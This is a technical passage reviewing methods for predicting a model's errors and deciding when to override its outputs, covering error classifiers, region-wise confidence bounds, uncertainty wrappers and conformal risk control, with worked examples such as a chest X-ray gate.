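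Tests of Risk Advisor's error prediction covered nine real data set-ups and six types of base model, in 27 combinations. Its AUROC was higher than that of the base model's own confidence score in 23 combinations, equal to two decimal places in three, and lower in one. Using Risk Advisor instead of the confidence score raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a random forest predicting which law students would pass the bar exam, but only from 0.78 to 0.80 for a deep network on CIFAR-10. Risk Advisor also beat Trust Score, which compares an input's distance from known examples of the predicted class and of other classes, in all but one combination.

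Risk Advisor's final score adds the average probability of error to its entropy, so the score should not be used directly as an estimate of error risk. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 1.5, while 0.9 gives only 1.37. A gate using this score would therefore rank an output with an even chance of being wrong as riskier than one with a 90% chance. An override that compares risks should use the average probability itself.

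*Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (Qiu and Miikkulainen, 2022) presents RED, a method that learns a correction to the base model's top class probability. Each training case has a target of 1 if the base model was right and 0 if it was wrong. RED subtracts the top class probability from this target and trains a Gaussian process to predict the difference. A Gaussian process bases its prediction on similar training cases and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. RED measures similarity using both the original features and the base model's full vector of class probabilities. If the base model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and the predicted correction is −0.30, the new confidence score is 0.65. For an input unlike any training case, the correction is close to zero, so the score stays near the original probability.

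Qiu and Miikkulainen compared RED with seven other methods on 125 mostly small datasets. They focused on average precision, which is the share of flagged outputs that are actually wrong, averaged over different thresholds. RED was significantly better than the top class probability on 87 datasets and not significantly different on 35. By AUROC, it was better on 61 and worse on one.

The gains were smaller for large image models. On CIFAR-10, RED raised average precision from 47.1% to 49.9% for one network and from 48.8% to 52.5% for another. Introspection-Net, a neural network trained to predict correctness from the base model's raw scores, reached 42.1% and 40.5%. A trained error classifier can therefore do worse than the unchanged top class probability. RED reduces this risk by starting from that probability.

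### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that a trained error classifier helps most when the base model's confidence is a poor guide to its errors. In Gogulapati's study, the base model's top class probability already ranked its errors well, with an AUROC of 0.923. The distance between an image's hidden activations and the average for its predicted class reached only 0.822. A logistic regression that combined this distance with the top probability and the entropy scored 0.881, so adding the distance made the ranking worse, though it slightly reduced the calibration error. The study covers one training run on one dataset and uses a simple distance measure.

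Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found a similar pattern in a larger test with corrupted, stylised and unusually difficult images. For one vision transformer, the top class probability had an average AUROC of 0.854, higher than any of the 18 existing alternatives. They explain that hidden activations mostly repeat information already in the class probabilities about how clearly an image belongs to one class. Their own score, CANARY, removes the directions in the activations that carry this information and measures whether what remains is typical of the predicted class. Combining it with the top class probability raised the AUROC by only 0.001 for that transformer, but by 0.009 for a model whose confidence was less reliable. They did not test a trained error classifier, so the results apply to ready-made scores. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond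 Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also reports that careful evaluations have rarely found elaborate scores to be better than simple confidence. It cites a medical benchmark in which no single score was best in every setting.

Lafon and colleagues found much larger gains with CLIP. They tested 13 image datasets, training the error classifier on labelled images from each. Their main measure, the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate, was on average 40.7 percentage points lower than with the top class probability. CLIP had not been trained to classify images from these datasets, so the labels gave the error classifier information that the base model lacked. The method needed about 2.5% of ImageNet's training data to beat the baseline.

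The advantage almost disappeared when Lafon and colleagues trained the error classifier on a general collection of captioned images and applied it to 12 other datasets. The average false-positive rate fell only from 70.5% to 68.6%, and it rose on four of the datasets. An organisation will therefore probably need labelled cases from its own setting.

Nguyen Hong and colleagues report large improvements on 12 sets of medical images, but some of the evidence is weak. Their base model averages the predictions of several networks, and the error classifier uses the top probability and the entropy of that average. With only two classes, the top probability determines the entropy, so the entropy adds no information. On a set of head scans, their measure of errors among accepted cases fell from 0.033 to 0.009. But the reported percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 images, in which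 the base model got three wrong and the error classifier caught one of them.

For language models, hidden activations usually add a little to simpler features. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether an answer will be right before the model states it. Token probabilities and features of the question gave an AUROC of 0.681, and adding hidden activations raised it by about 0.05. The activations had 24,576 dimensions and initially outweighed the other features, so the study compressed them before adding them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found a gain of about three percentage points or less over the best baseline, roughly the size of the variation between test runs. Whether an answer is correct depends on facts about the world that the model's activations may not reflect.

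*HARISSA* (2026) found that activations recorded after the answer predict correctness better than those recorded before it, when the model has processed only the question. An override can use the later activations. In *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (2025), error classifiers that used average token probabilities, a simple confidence measure, often caught no errors on tests of idiom and metaphor. More detailed measures of each sentence's predictability worked better.

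### Low precision when errors are rare

If the base model is wrong on 5% of cases, an error classifier that never predicts an error is 95% accurate but catches no errors. AUROC avoids this problem, but it can still make the classifier look better than it is, because it does not depend on how common errors are. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, is the measure that matters when flagged outputs are replaced.

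Suppose the base model gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, the error classifier has an AUROC of 0.90, and its scores for right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The table shows the result at three thresholds. The last column assumes a replacement that corrects 70% of the wrong outputs it receives and makes 12% of the right ones wrong.

| Errors caught | False alarms | Precision | Fixes minus breaks |
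|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (50%) | 330 | 43% | +135 |
| 400 (80%) | 1,580 | 20% | +90 |
| 450 (90%) | 2,830 | 14% | −25 |

To catch 80% of the errors, the gate has to flag 1,980 cases, and the base model already got four out of five of those right. Catching 90% makes the whole system worse than no override. If the base model got 20% of cases wrong, the same error classifier would have a precision of 55% at the threshold that catches 80% of errors. The classifier's precision tends to fall as the base model improves, even if the classifier's AUROC stays the same.

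Gogulapati reports an AUROC of 0.923 for a real model with an error rate of 7.1%. Flagging the 1,000 least confident of 10,000 outputs catches 425 of the 708 errors, but the other 575 flagged outputs are correct. Whether this is good enough depends on how often the replacement for a correct output is wrong.

The errors a model makes with the most confidence are the hardest to catch. When Gogulapati ranked the outputs by entropy, flagging the least confident 30% caught 665 errors. Flagging another 2,000 images caught only 35 more, a precision below 2%, and the last 8 errors were among the 5,000 most confident outputs. A confidence score by definition ranks such errors among the safest cases. Other features can help only if the input is unusual. Shin and Kim note that their method cannot detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class, because its activations resemble those of correct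 cases.

### Problems with the training data

A strong base model makes few mistakes on its training data, so those data are a poor source of examples for an error classifier. Gogulapati's base model had an average loss of 0.0068 on its training images and 0.379 on the test images, more than 50 times as much. If such a model were wrong on 0.2% of its 45,000 training images and 7% of new ones, an error classifier trained on the training images would have only 90 errors to learn from, many of them probably odd or mislabelled images. It would greatly underestimate the risk on new images. The confidence scores it learned from would also be much higher than those in use.

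Several published systems nevertheless train on the base model's training data. Risk Advisor does this, and RED adds validation data. *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026) trains one of its two classifiers on the base model's mistakes on its training data. Qiu and Miikkulainen point out that RED cannot work if the base model makes no errors on the available data, and suggest reserving some cases that include at least one error.

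Swarup and Hiremath (2026), in *PRISM*, recommend using held-out or out-of-fold predictions instead. To produce out-of-fold predictions, a developer divides the training data into, for example, five parts, trains a model on four of them and records its errors on the fifth, then repeats this for each of the other parts. This uses all the labelled data, but it requires retraining, and the errors come from five similar models rather than the deployed one. If the user cannot retrain the model, held-out cases are the practical choice. The user of a purchased model should preferably collect new cases, since the vendor may have trained the model on any public dataset.

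Wrong labels are another problem, because a correct output with a wrong label looks like an error. Suppose the base model gets 500 of 10,000 two-class cases wrong and 2% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. Of the 9,500 correct outputs, 190 will look like errors. Of the 500 real errors, 10 will look correct because the label contains the same mistake. The error classifier then trains on 680 apparent errors, 28% of which are correct outputs. If the labelling mistakes follow a pattern, such as one clinic's habit of recording mild pneumonia as "clear", the error classifier learns that pattern and sends correct outputs to the replacement. A second radiologist could recheck the 680 apparent errors instead of all 10,000 cases, but would miss the 10 real errors that look correct.

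## Estimating the error rate region by region

An error classifier gives every input its own score, but nobody can check the score of a single input, because the output is either right or wrong. The error rate of a stated region is easier to verify. The hospital can count how often the base model mislabels portable images of patients over 80 and calculate the uncertainty in the resulting error rate. It can also tell a radiologist or a regulator in one sentence when the gate will fire. But every input in the region gets the same error estimate, even if some are much riskier than others.

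### Confidence bounds for one region

Two errors in 40 cases and 20 errors in 400 both give an error rate of 5%, but the larger sample is much more reliable. A one-sided confidence bound expresses the difference. The usual exact version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the error rate u at which so few errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With k errors in n cases, u solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05.

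The upper bound on the error rate is about 15% for a region with 2 errors in 40 cases and about 7% for a region with 20 errors in 400. A gate that passes the base model's outputs only in regions where the bound is below 10% will pass them in the larger region and override them in the smaller one.

Suppose the hospital splits the region of 400 cases into ten regions of 40. If each new region contains 2 errors, each has an upper bound of 15%, so the split has made the estimates less reliable without showing any difference between the regions. If one region contains all 20 errors, its error rate is 50%, and the other nine have no errors and an upper bound of about 7% each, the same as the original region. Finer regions are therefore worth the smaller samples only if they separate cases with different error rates.

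An upper bound on the base model's error rate can justify passing its outputs. To justify switching, the hospital needs a lower bound on the base model's error rate and an upper bound on the replacement's. In region B of the earlier example, the base model made 45 errors in 150 cases and the replacement made 15. The lower bound for the base model is about 24% and the upper bound for the replacement is about 15%, so switching looks worthwhile even if both bounds are taken as the true rates. In region C, the two models made 25 and 28 errors in 50 cases, which is too close to show which is better.

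These bounds assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 400 images come from 40 patients, with ten images each, and the model gets either all or none of a patient's images wrong. The 20 errors then come from 2 of the 40 patients, and the correct bound is 15%.

### Decision trees and rules

A decision tree can find the regions automatically from the same right-or-wrong labels as any other error classifier. It splits the cases on one feature at a time, using the split that best separates errors from correct outputs. Each final group, or leaf, is a region with a readable description, such as "portable machine, patient over 80, labelled clear". The builder should then count the errors in each leaf on fresh cases, because the splits partly fit chance patterns in the cases used to build the tree.

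The main weakness of a tree is its hard boundaries. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, give the example of a pedestrian detector whose estimated risk may jump when the distance rises from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tested five softer alternatives on simulated street scenes, including random forests, which average many trees, and fuzzy trees, which divide a case between neighbouring branches. All five made the estimates smoother, and random forests had the most promising accuracy. But they were slower and harder to interpret than a single tree, and a fuzzy tree with eight levels may draw on 256 leaves for one estimate. The bound for a single leaf relies on counting errors in that leaf's region, so it does not carry over directly to a mixture of leaves.

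A rule learner searches for combinations of conditions that pick out mostly errors, and leaves the remaining cases uncovered. Gao, Singh and Mooney (2022), in *Towards Automated Error Analysis*, applied one to ViLBERT, a model that answers questions about images. They described each case by features such as the words in the question and the objects in the image. They learned rules from 90% of the cases and dropped any rule if the model got fewer than 60% of the matching cases in the other 10% wrong. One rule covers "what" questions that mention a letter, and ViLBERT got 82.7% of these wrong. The 404 rules covered only 14.1% of ViLBERT's errors. For RoBERTa, a language model answering common-sense questions, 81 rules covered 60.8% of the errors.

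Gao and colleagues then used 40 of the rules to identify questions that require reading text in an image, and sent those questions to M4C, a model designed for that task. On the final test, M4C alone scored 55.28%, ViLBERT alone scored 69.64%, and the combination scored 69.82%. The gain was small partly because the rules matched only 3.86% of questions.

Some of the rules cannot work in a gate because they refer to the correct answer, for example by requiring that it name an American state. The 60% filter also ignores sample size. A rule that matches five held-out cases, three of them errors, passes the filter even though the lower 95% bound on its error rate is only 19%.

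### Nearest neighbours and clusters

Another approach draws a separate region around each new input. To estimate the base model's accuracy there, the system finds the labelled cases most similar to the input (40, for example) and counts how many the model got wrong. This method can identify error-prone regions of any shape, but it assumes that similar inputs have similar error risks. Using more cases makes the estimate more reliable but brings in cases less similar to the input.

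This trade-off becomes much worse as the number of features grows. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, gives the best achievable estimation error as roughly proportional to n^(−β/(2β + d)), where n is the number of labelled cases, d is the number of features, and β measures how smoothly the risk varies. When β = 1, meaning the risk can change only by a limited amount per unit of distance, halving the estimation error takes 16 times as many cases with two features and 4,096 times as many with ten.

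Trust Score also uses distances but does not count the base model's errors. Lahoti and colleagues describe it as the input's distance to the nearest dense group of cases from another class, divided by its distance to the nearest dense group from the predicted class. Distances of 6 and 2 give a score of 3, which supports the prediction. A score below 1 means the input is closer to another class. Trust Score needs only labelled examples, but it produces a ratio rather than an error rate. Lahoti and colleagues warn that the method depends heavily on how distance is measured and can deteriorate when there are many features.

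Clustering divides past cases into fixed groups before any new input arrives. An algorithm such as k-means groups similar cases, often using hidden activations or another learned summary, and the builder counts the errors in each cluster. A cluster can be large enough for a useful bound on its error rate, but the cases in it may have very different error risks. A cluster also has no description until somebody examines its members. When Gao and colleagues clustered ViLBERT's errors, they found that words for question types, such as "why", lay close to the cluster centres. They then used the dataset's 65 official question types instead.

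### Groups named in advance

Experts can also define the groups before they see any errors. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide driving conditions by weather and time of day and count how often an object detector finds the people in an image. The detector missed 35% of people both overall and in clear daylight, but in fog at dawn or dusk it missed 17 of 22 (77%). The lower 95% bound on that miss rate is 58%, well above the overall rate. However, several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same image, and the group stands out partly because its miss rate is among the highest in the data.

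Combining conditions soon produces groups with very few cases. The detector missed the only truck that appeared in fog at night, which gives a raw miss rate of 100%. CUBICS adds two imaginary cases to every group, by default one hit and one miss, so its estimate for this group is 67%. The choice of imaginary cases matters little in large groups. Changing the imaginary cases from mostly misses to mostly hits lowered the estimated miss rate for people in fog at dawn or dusk from 78% to 72%, but barely changed the estimate for clear daylight.

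Misassigned cases can also distort a small group's estimated error rate. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-daylight results into the foggy group, even small amounts visibly improved that group's apparent performance. If a faulty weather sensor put 1% of the 4,242 clear-daylight cases in the foggy group, the detector would appear to have found about 32 of 64 people, a miss rate of 50% instead of 77%. When the conditions are uncertain, CUBICS divides each result among the possible groups, so a failure with an 80% chance of belonging to one group adds 0.8 to that group's failure count.

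Experts may also miss the condition that matters. A tree or a clustering algorithm can find it, but only if the features contain some information about it.

### Uncertainty wrappers

*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the uncertainty wrapper, which bounds a model's failure rate under different operating conditions while treating the model as a black box. A quality model measures conditions that could affect the input, for example with a rain sensor. A decision tree divides the model's intended scope into leaves according to these conditions, and a separate set of labelled cases supplies an upper confidence bound on the failure rate in each leaf. The wrapper also checks whether the input lies within the intended scope.

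A scope model estimates the chance that the input falls outside the conditions for which the developers built the base model. For a system that reads German traffic signs, it might check whether the car is still in Germany. Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute behind the method, also describes a check based on the statistical distance between current inputs and the development data. One cautious way to combine the scope estimate with the leaf's error bound is to treat every out-of-scope output as wrong. If the bound is 2% and the chance of being out of scope is 5%, the error risk is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.9%.

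The most recent full version appears to be in Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*. As a car approaches a traffic sign, the base model classifies a series of images and the system takes a majority vote. The tree uses image conditions such as rain or darkness, as well as information from the series, including the share of outputs that agree with the vote. Groß and colleagues limited the tree to eight levels, pruned it until every leaf had at least 200 calibration images, and calculated each bound at 99.9% confidence.

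Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. The wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72%, for 65.9% of the images. Only a large leaf can have a bound this low, because at 99.9% confidence, 200 independent cases with no errors give a bound of 3.4%, and a bound of 0.72% requires about 960 such cases.

Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the error risks of successive images, so that two images with a 10% risk each would give a combined risk of 1%. This greatly underestimated the errors, because rain or a dirty lens affects the whole series. The wrapper did not underestimate the errors on the test data, but its bounds also depend on related images, since the calibration data came from only 392 series, each repeated under 28 artificial sets of conditions. The true confidence is therefore probably lower than 99.9%.

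*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to models that identify cell types in blood samples. Giving the tree the base model's output improved the estimates. Further features, such as how densely similar cells clustered, helped for some cell types but not for B cells and T cells, which the base models already identified well. The calibration data contained about 2.3 million cells from only 33 donors. Both this study and the traffic-sign study left out the scope model because all their data were in scope.

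The wrapper's main statistical alternative is conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) found the wrapper more reliable for estimating the error risk of a single answer, which conformal prediction was not designed to do. In August 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project that may lead to a standard for measuring uncertainty in AI systems. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project is contributing to it.

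### Searching many regions

An ordinary confidence bound applies only to a region chosen before looking at the errors. Suppose the base model has an error risk of 5% everywhere and a builder examines 100 separate regions of 40 cases each. By chance, about 13 regions will contain no errors, and about five will contain at least five errors, an apparent error rate of 12.5% or more. Those five regions have the same 5% risk as the rest, so their high error counts are no reason to override the model there.

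Upper bounds have the same problem. Each 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so on average as many as five in 100 may be too low. A builder who picks the regions with the lowest bounds is especially likely to pick regions whose bounds are too low. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of candidate regions. With 100 candidates, each bound needs 99.95% confidence, and the chance that any of them is too low is at most 5%.

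| Errors | Cases | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one region | Upper bound, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 5% | 14.9% | 26.6% |
| 20 | 400 | 5% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 200 | 4,000 | 5% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

The correction adds almost 12 points to the bound for the smallest region but less than one point for the largest. A builder can reduce the correction by searching for regions in one set of cases and counting errors in another, because it then needs to cover only the regions the search selected.

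In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) calculate margins that hold at once for many overlapping regions, or even infinitely many. They repeatedly resample the labelled cases with replacement, each time recording the largest gap between any region's new error rate and its original one, after adjusting for region size. They then use a high percentile of these gaps to set the margins. Because overlapping regions share cases, the margins can be smaller than those from dividing the 5% among the regions.

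One example used 4,000 cases to check a method meant to succeed 90% of the time, across 1,275 intervals of a single feature that ranged from 0 to 5. With 95% confidence, the success rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. Without the adjustment for size, the margins were too wide to be useful except for the largest intervals. The adjustment did make the margins for the very largest intervals somewhat wider. The guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows very large.

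Cherian and Candès offer a less strict guarantee for flagging regions with unusually high error rates, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. With the limit set at 10%, they applied it to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. This guarantee may be enough for choosing which regions to override if the replacement is good, since a false flag then mainly causes unnecessary switches. Declaring a region safe calls for the stricter version, because a mistake there leaves errors uncorrected.

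### Guarantees for single inputs and for groups

Using smaller and smaller regions does not give a guaranteed error risk for every input. One base model might have a 5% chance of error on each input, while another is always wrong on 5% of inputs and always right on the rest. If the second model's errors are scattered finely enough and no exact input occurs twice, the two models produce records that look the same. But the error risk of a given input is 5% under the first model and either 0% or 100% under the second. An interval that is valid without assumptions has to allow for both possibilities.

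Barber used this problem to derive a lower limit on the length of such intervals. If the true error risk is 5% everywhere, any method that gives valid 95% intervals for all distributions must produce intervals that average at least 50 percentage points long, however much data it has. An interval from 0% to 50% is of little use in a gate. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for averages and medians. Assuming that risk varies smoothly allows much shorter intervals, but they may be invalid if the assumption is false.

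*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits the original results, on prediction intervals for numerical outcomes, to Vovk (2012) and to Lei and Wasserman (2014). They proved that a method with guaranteed coverage at practically every input must produce intervals of infinite expected length, unless some exact inputs recur. A guarantee over the whole population is possible but can hide serious failures. For example, intervals that contain the true outcome for 95% of all patients might contain it for none of those under 25.

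Barber and colleagues then asked for 95% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in a single group making up 10% of the population, they would affect only 5% of its members. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better, so the intervals will usually be very wide.

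Useful guarantees are possible when the builder limits the groups, for example to a fixed list of age bands. Barber and colleagues' method calculates a margin for each group and gives every input the widest margin among the groups that contain it. The method also works for large families of groups, such as all sets of patients within some distance of a given patient, if the family is simple enough relative to the number of cases.

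*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) cites a limit of Kd/(n + 1) on the gap between the promised and actual coverage of these group guarantees. Here n is the number of calibration cases, d is the number of functions that describe the groups, and K must be larger to include smaller groups. Doubling K therefore requires about twice as many cases to keep the same limit. In simulations with four overlapping groups, *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) found that two methods that used the group definitions had accurate coverage, while a method that weighted cases by their closeness to the input did worse.

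Overlapping groups create a practical difficulty because ten yes-or-no characteristics can produce 1,024 combinations, most of them nearly empty. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, avoid this by calibrating within each original group and combining the resulting sets of answers. This keeps the guarantee for every group but may make the sets larger than necessary. They also calibrate the combined system directly, which sometimes gives smaller sets, but neither approach is always better.

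Aldirawi and Guo also show how many cases a group needs before a guarantee can be informative. Suppose a system must keep the average loss in a group to at most 5%, where the worst possible loss is 1, and the group's ten cases so far had no loss. If exactly one of the eleven cases, including the next one, has a loss of 1, and each is equally likely to be that case, the chance that it is the next one is 1 in 11, or about 9%. A system that relaxed its most cautious setting after ten cases without loss could therefore exceed the 5% limit. They prove that any deterministic rule that relies only on the group's own cases must keep its most cautious setting until the group has at least 19 cases, or at least 99 for a 1% limit.

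## Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A builder who tries many thresholds on the same labelled cases tends to pick one that looks safer than it is. Several statistical methods correct for this and limit the risk at the chosen threshold. Depending on the method, the limit applies to how often the whole system causes a serious loss, how many of the base model's errors get past the gate, or how much worse the replacement may be than the model it replaces.

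### Keeping the base model's output as often as possible

Joshi and colleagues start with an organisation that wants to change its existing model's decisions as rarely as possible. The organisation defines a serious loss as any loss at or above some cutoff, and sets a risk budget ε, the highest probability of a serious loss that it will accept. The problem is then to

maximise P(h(X) = f(X)) subject to P(serious loss under h) ≤ ε.

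The hospital might count a missed pneumonia (10 units) as serious and a needless second look (1 unit) as minor. The budget then limits how often pneumonia is missed, but not the number of needless second looks.

Let e_f(x) and e_r(x) now stand for the probability of a serious loss from the base model's output and from the replacement. In the theory, the replacement is whichever available action has the lowest probability of a serious loss, and this may be the base model's own choice. The score is

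Δ(x) = e_f(x) − e_r(x),

the same difference in risk as in the basic rule for overriding, except that it can't be negative. Joshi and colleagues prove that the best policy switches only where Δ is largest. Every switch reduces agreement with the base model by the same amount, so the organisation should start with the switches that remove the most risk and stop as soon as it is within budget.

In the earlier three-region example, the base model made 110 errors in 1,000 cases, and switching reduced the risk only in region B, by 20 percentage points. With a budget of 11% or more, the best policy never overrides. With a budget of 9.5%, it switches 75 of B's 150 cases to remove 15 expected errors. With a budget of 8%, it switches all of B, and no combination of these two models can achieve a lower error rate. The threshold on Δ serves the same purpose as the earlier switching cost c, but here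 the organisation chooses the budget, which determines the threshold.

### Running the algorithm by hand

The true probabilities are unknown, so the builder estimates them with a model trained on separate data. These estimates determine the replacement and the score for every input. The calibration set then fixes the threshold in four steps:

1. Score the n calibration cases. The candidate thresholds are these scores, plus 0 (always override) and a value above every possible score (never override).
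2. For each candidate, count the serious losses v that the combined system would have caused on the calibration cases.
3. Estimate the risk as (v + 1)/(n + 1), which adds one imaginary case with a serious loss.
4. Choose the largest candidate with an estimated risk of at most ε. If there is none, always override and report that no candidate met the budget.

Suppose the budget is 20% and there are nine calibration cases, with scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80. The base model's output causes a serious loss in the cases that score 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The table compares a replacement that never causes a serious loss with an imperfect one that does so in the cases that score 0.08 and 0.60.

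| Threshold | Cases overridden | Serious losses, safe replacement | Estimated risk | Serious losses, imperfect replacement | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.05 | 9 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.12 | 7 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.30 |
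| 0.60 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Never override | 0 | 3 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.40 |

With the safe replacement, the largest threshold within budget is 0.50. The gate overrides three of the nine cases and prevents two of the three serious losses. With the imperfect replacement, the threshold has to fall to 0.20, so the gate overrides six cases.

### Exact control with an always-safe replacement

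If the hospital also knew the outcome of the next patient's case, the tenth, it could choose the largest threshold at which at most 20% of all ten cases end in a serious loss. If the ten cases are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the next case is equally likely to be any of the ten. Its chance of a serious loss at that threshold is therefore at most 20%.

The tenth outcome is unknown, so the algorithm counts it as a serious loss, the worst case. The resulting threshold is the same as or lower than it would be with the true outcome, so at least as many cases go to the replacement. If the replacement never causes a serious loss, sending it more cases cannot increase the risk, and the 20% limit still holds.

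*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to any bounded loss that never rises as a setting becomes more cautious. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is also at most 2/(n + 1) below the limit, under a continuity condition and if the limit is tight enough to matter. In one test, the method was set to limit the share of tumour pixels that a segmentation model missed to 10%, and the average share missed across 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

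The unused part of the allowed risk can be larger when the calibration set is small. In *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, Bai and Ramdas (2026) calculate how much the original method leaves unused and show how to use it without losing the guarantee. With 50 calibration images and a 15% limit, their method raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95%, which let the classifier narrow its answers from an average of 10.77 possible labels to 8.92.

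If the replacement is always safe, Joshi and colleagues' guarantee keeps the risk within the limit for scores of any quality, even random ones, though random scores would require many more switches. With good scores and further regularity conditions, the algorithm agrees with the base model almost as often as the best possible policy does. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, except for a term that depends on errors in the scores.

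As with the group guarantees discussed earlier, the budget sets a minimum number of calibration cases. A 2% budget requires at least 49, and with fewer the algorithm always overrides the model.

### Imperfect replacements

Few replacements are always safe. A fixed action such as ordering more tests may qualify, but another model or a person usually won't. When the replacement isn't always safe, lowering the threshold prevents some serious losses and causes others, as the last column of the table shows. The estimated risk falls from 0.30 to 0.20 as the threshold rises, then rises to 0.40, falls to 0.30 and rises again. The proof fails because one step requires that lowering the threshold can only reduce the risk. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a non-monotone loss for which their method's expected loss is close to the maximum possible, whatever limit the user sets.

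One remedy is to force the loss to be monotone by counting a case as a serious loss if it would be one at the chosen threshold or at any more cautious one. For an override, this greatly increases the estimated risk. The most cautious threshold replaces every output, so every case that the replacement would get wrong counts against every threshold, even if the gate would leave it alone. In the example, the estimated risk never falls below 0.30, so no threshold meets the 20% budget. The guarantee also requires a setting that is always safe, so the builder would have to add one, such as withholding every answer.

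Another approach is to start at the cautious end, a threshold of 0, and stop at the first threshold that fails. With a budget of 30% and the imperfect replacement, this search picks 0.50, while Joshi and colleagues' algorithm picks 0.80 even though 0.60 is over budget. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) searches in this cautious direction. In one experiment, its method removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. The method kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the artificial monotone loss did, often many more. The direction of the search does not guarantee the limit by itself. The paper's proof allows an excess that depends on how smoothly the loss changes and how stable the chosen setting is.

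*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the risk can exceed the budget only to the extent that leaving a case out of the calibration set raises the loss on that case. In the 30% budget example, removing the case that scores 0.60 moves the threshold from 0.80 to 0.50. With 1,000 cases and good scores, removing one usually makes little difference. For an image classifier with a target of 90% accuracy on the answers it gave, Angelopoulos estimated the possible excess at 0.6 percentage points. A builder can subtract this estimate from the budget before choosing the threshold. But the estimate comes from resampling the calibration data, and nobody has yet proved that it is reliable.

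Without favourable conditions, the guaranteed limit is much looser. For losses that always have one safe setting, Angelopoulos proves that choosing from a fixed grid of thresholds limits the excess to roughly 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 cases and 101 thresholds, the full formula allows an excess of about 7.5 percentage points.

Joshi and colleagues obtain a faster rate for overrides. They show that the expected risk is at most

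ε + C log(n + 1)/(n + 1)

for large enough n, where C is a constant that depends on the data. The result requires independent cases, no ties between scores, a base model that exceeds the budget and a replacement that stays below it. Inputs with a given score must also benefit from switching on average, and this benefit must not disappear too quickly as the score approaches zero. The proof treats the estimated risk as a random walk through the cases in order of score. Removing one case shifts the walk by at most one step, so the threshold can move far only if the walk stays nearly level over a long stretch. If switching generally helps, such stretches grow only with the logarithm of n.

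The rate is less useful in practice than it looks because C can be enormous. With a 10% budget, a replacement that causes serious losses in 6% of cases, and perfectly accurate scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula in the paper's appendix gives C = 1.92 million. The bound is then below 100% only with more than 30 million calibration cases. C is even larger when scores are bunched near zero, as they typically are when most outputs are right. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect the excess to shrink quickly, but a hospital could not use it to calculate a safety margin.

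In simulations, the actual excess over the budget was small. With 200 calibration cases and a budget of 18%, the risk averaged about 18.6% with an imperfect replacement and was about 17.5% at the reported cutoff with an always-safe one.

### The chest X-ray experiment

Joshi and colleagues tested the algorithm on a public collection of chest X-rays with four diagnoses: normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity. The system chooses between no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. Each combination of action and diagnosis has a loss between 0 and 10. For example, doing nothing for a patient with pneumonia or COVID-19 has a loss of 10, and testing a healthy patient has a loss of 6.

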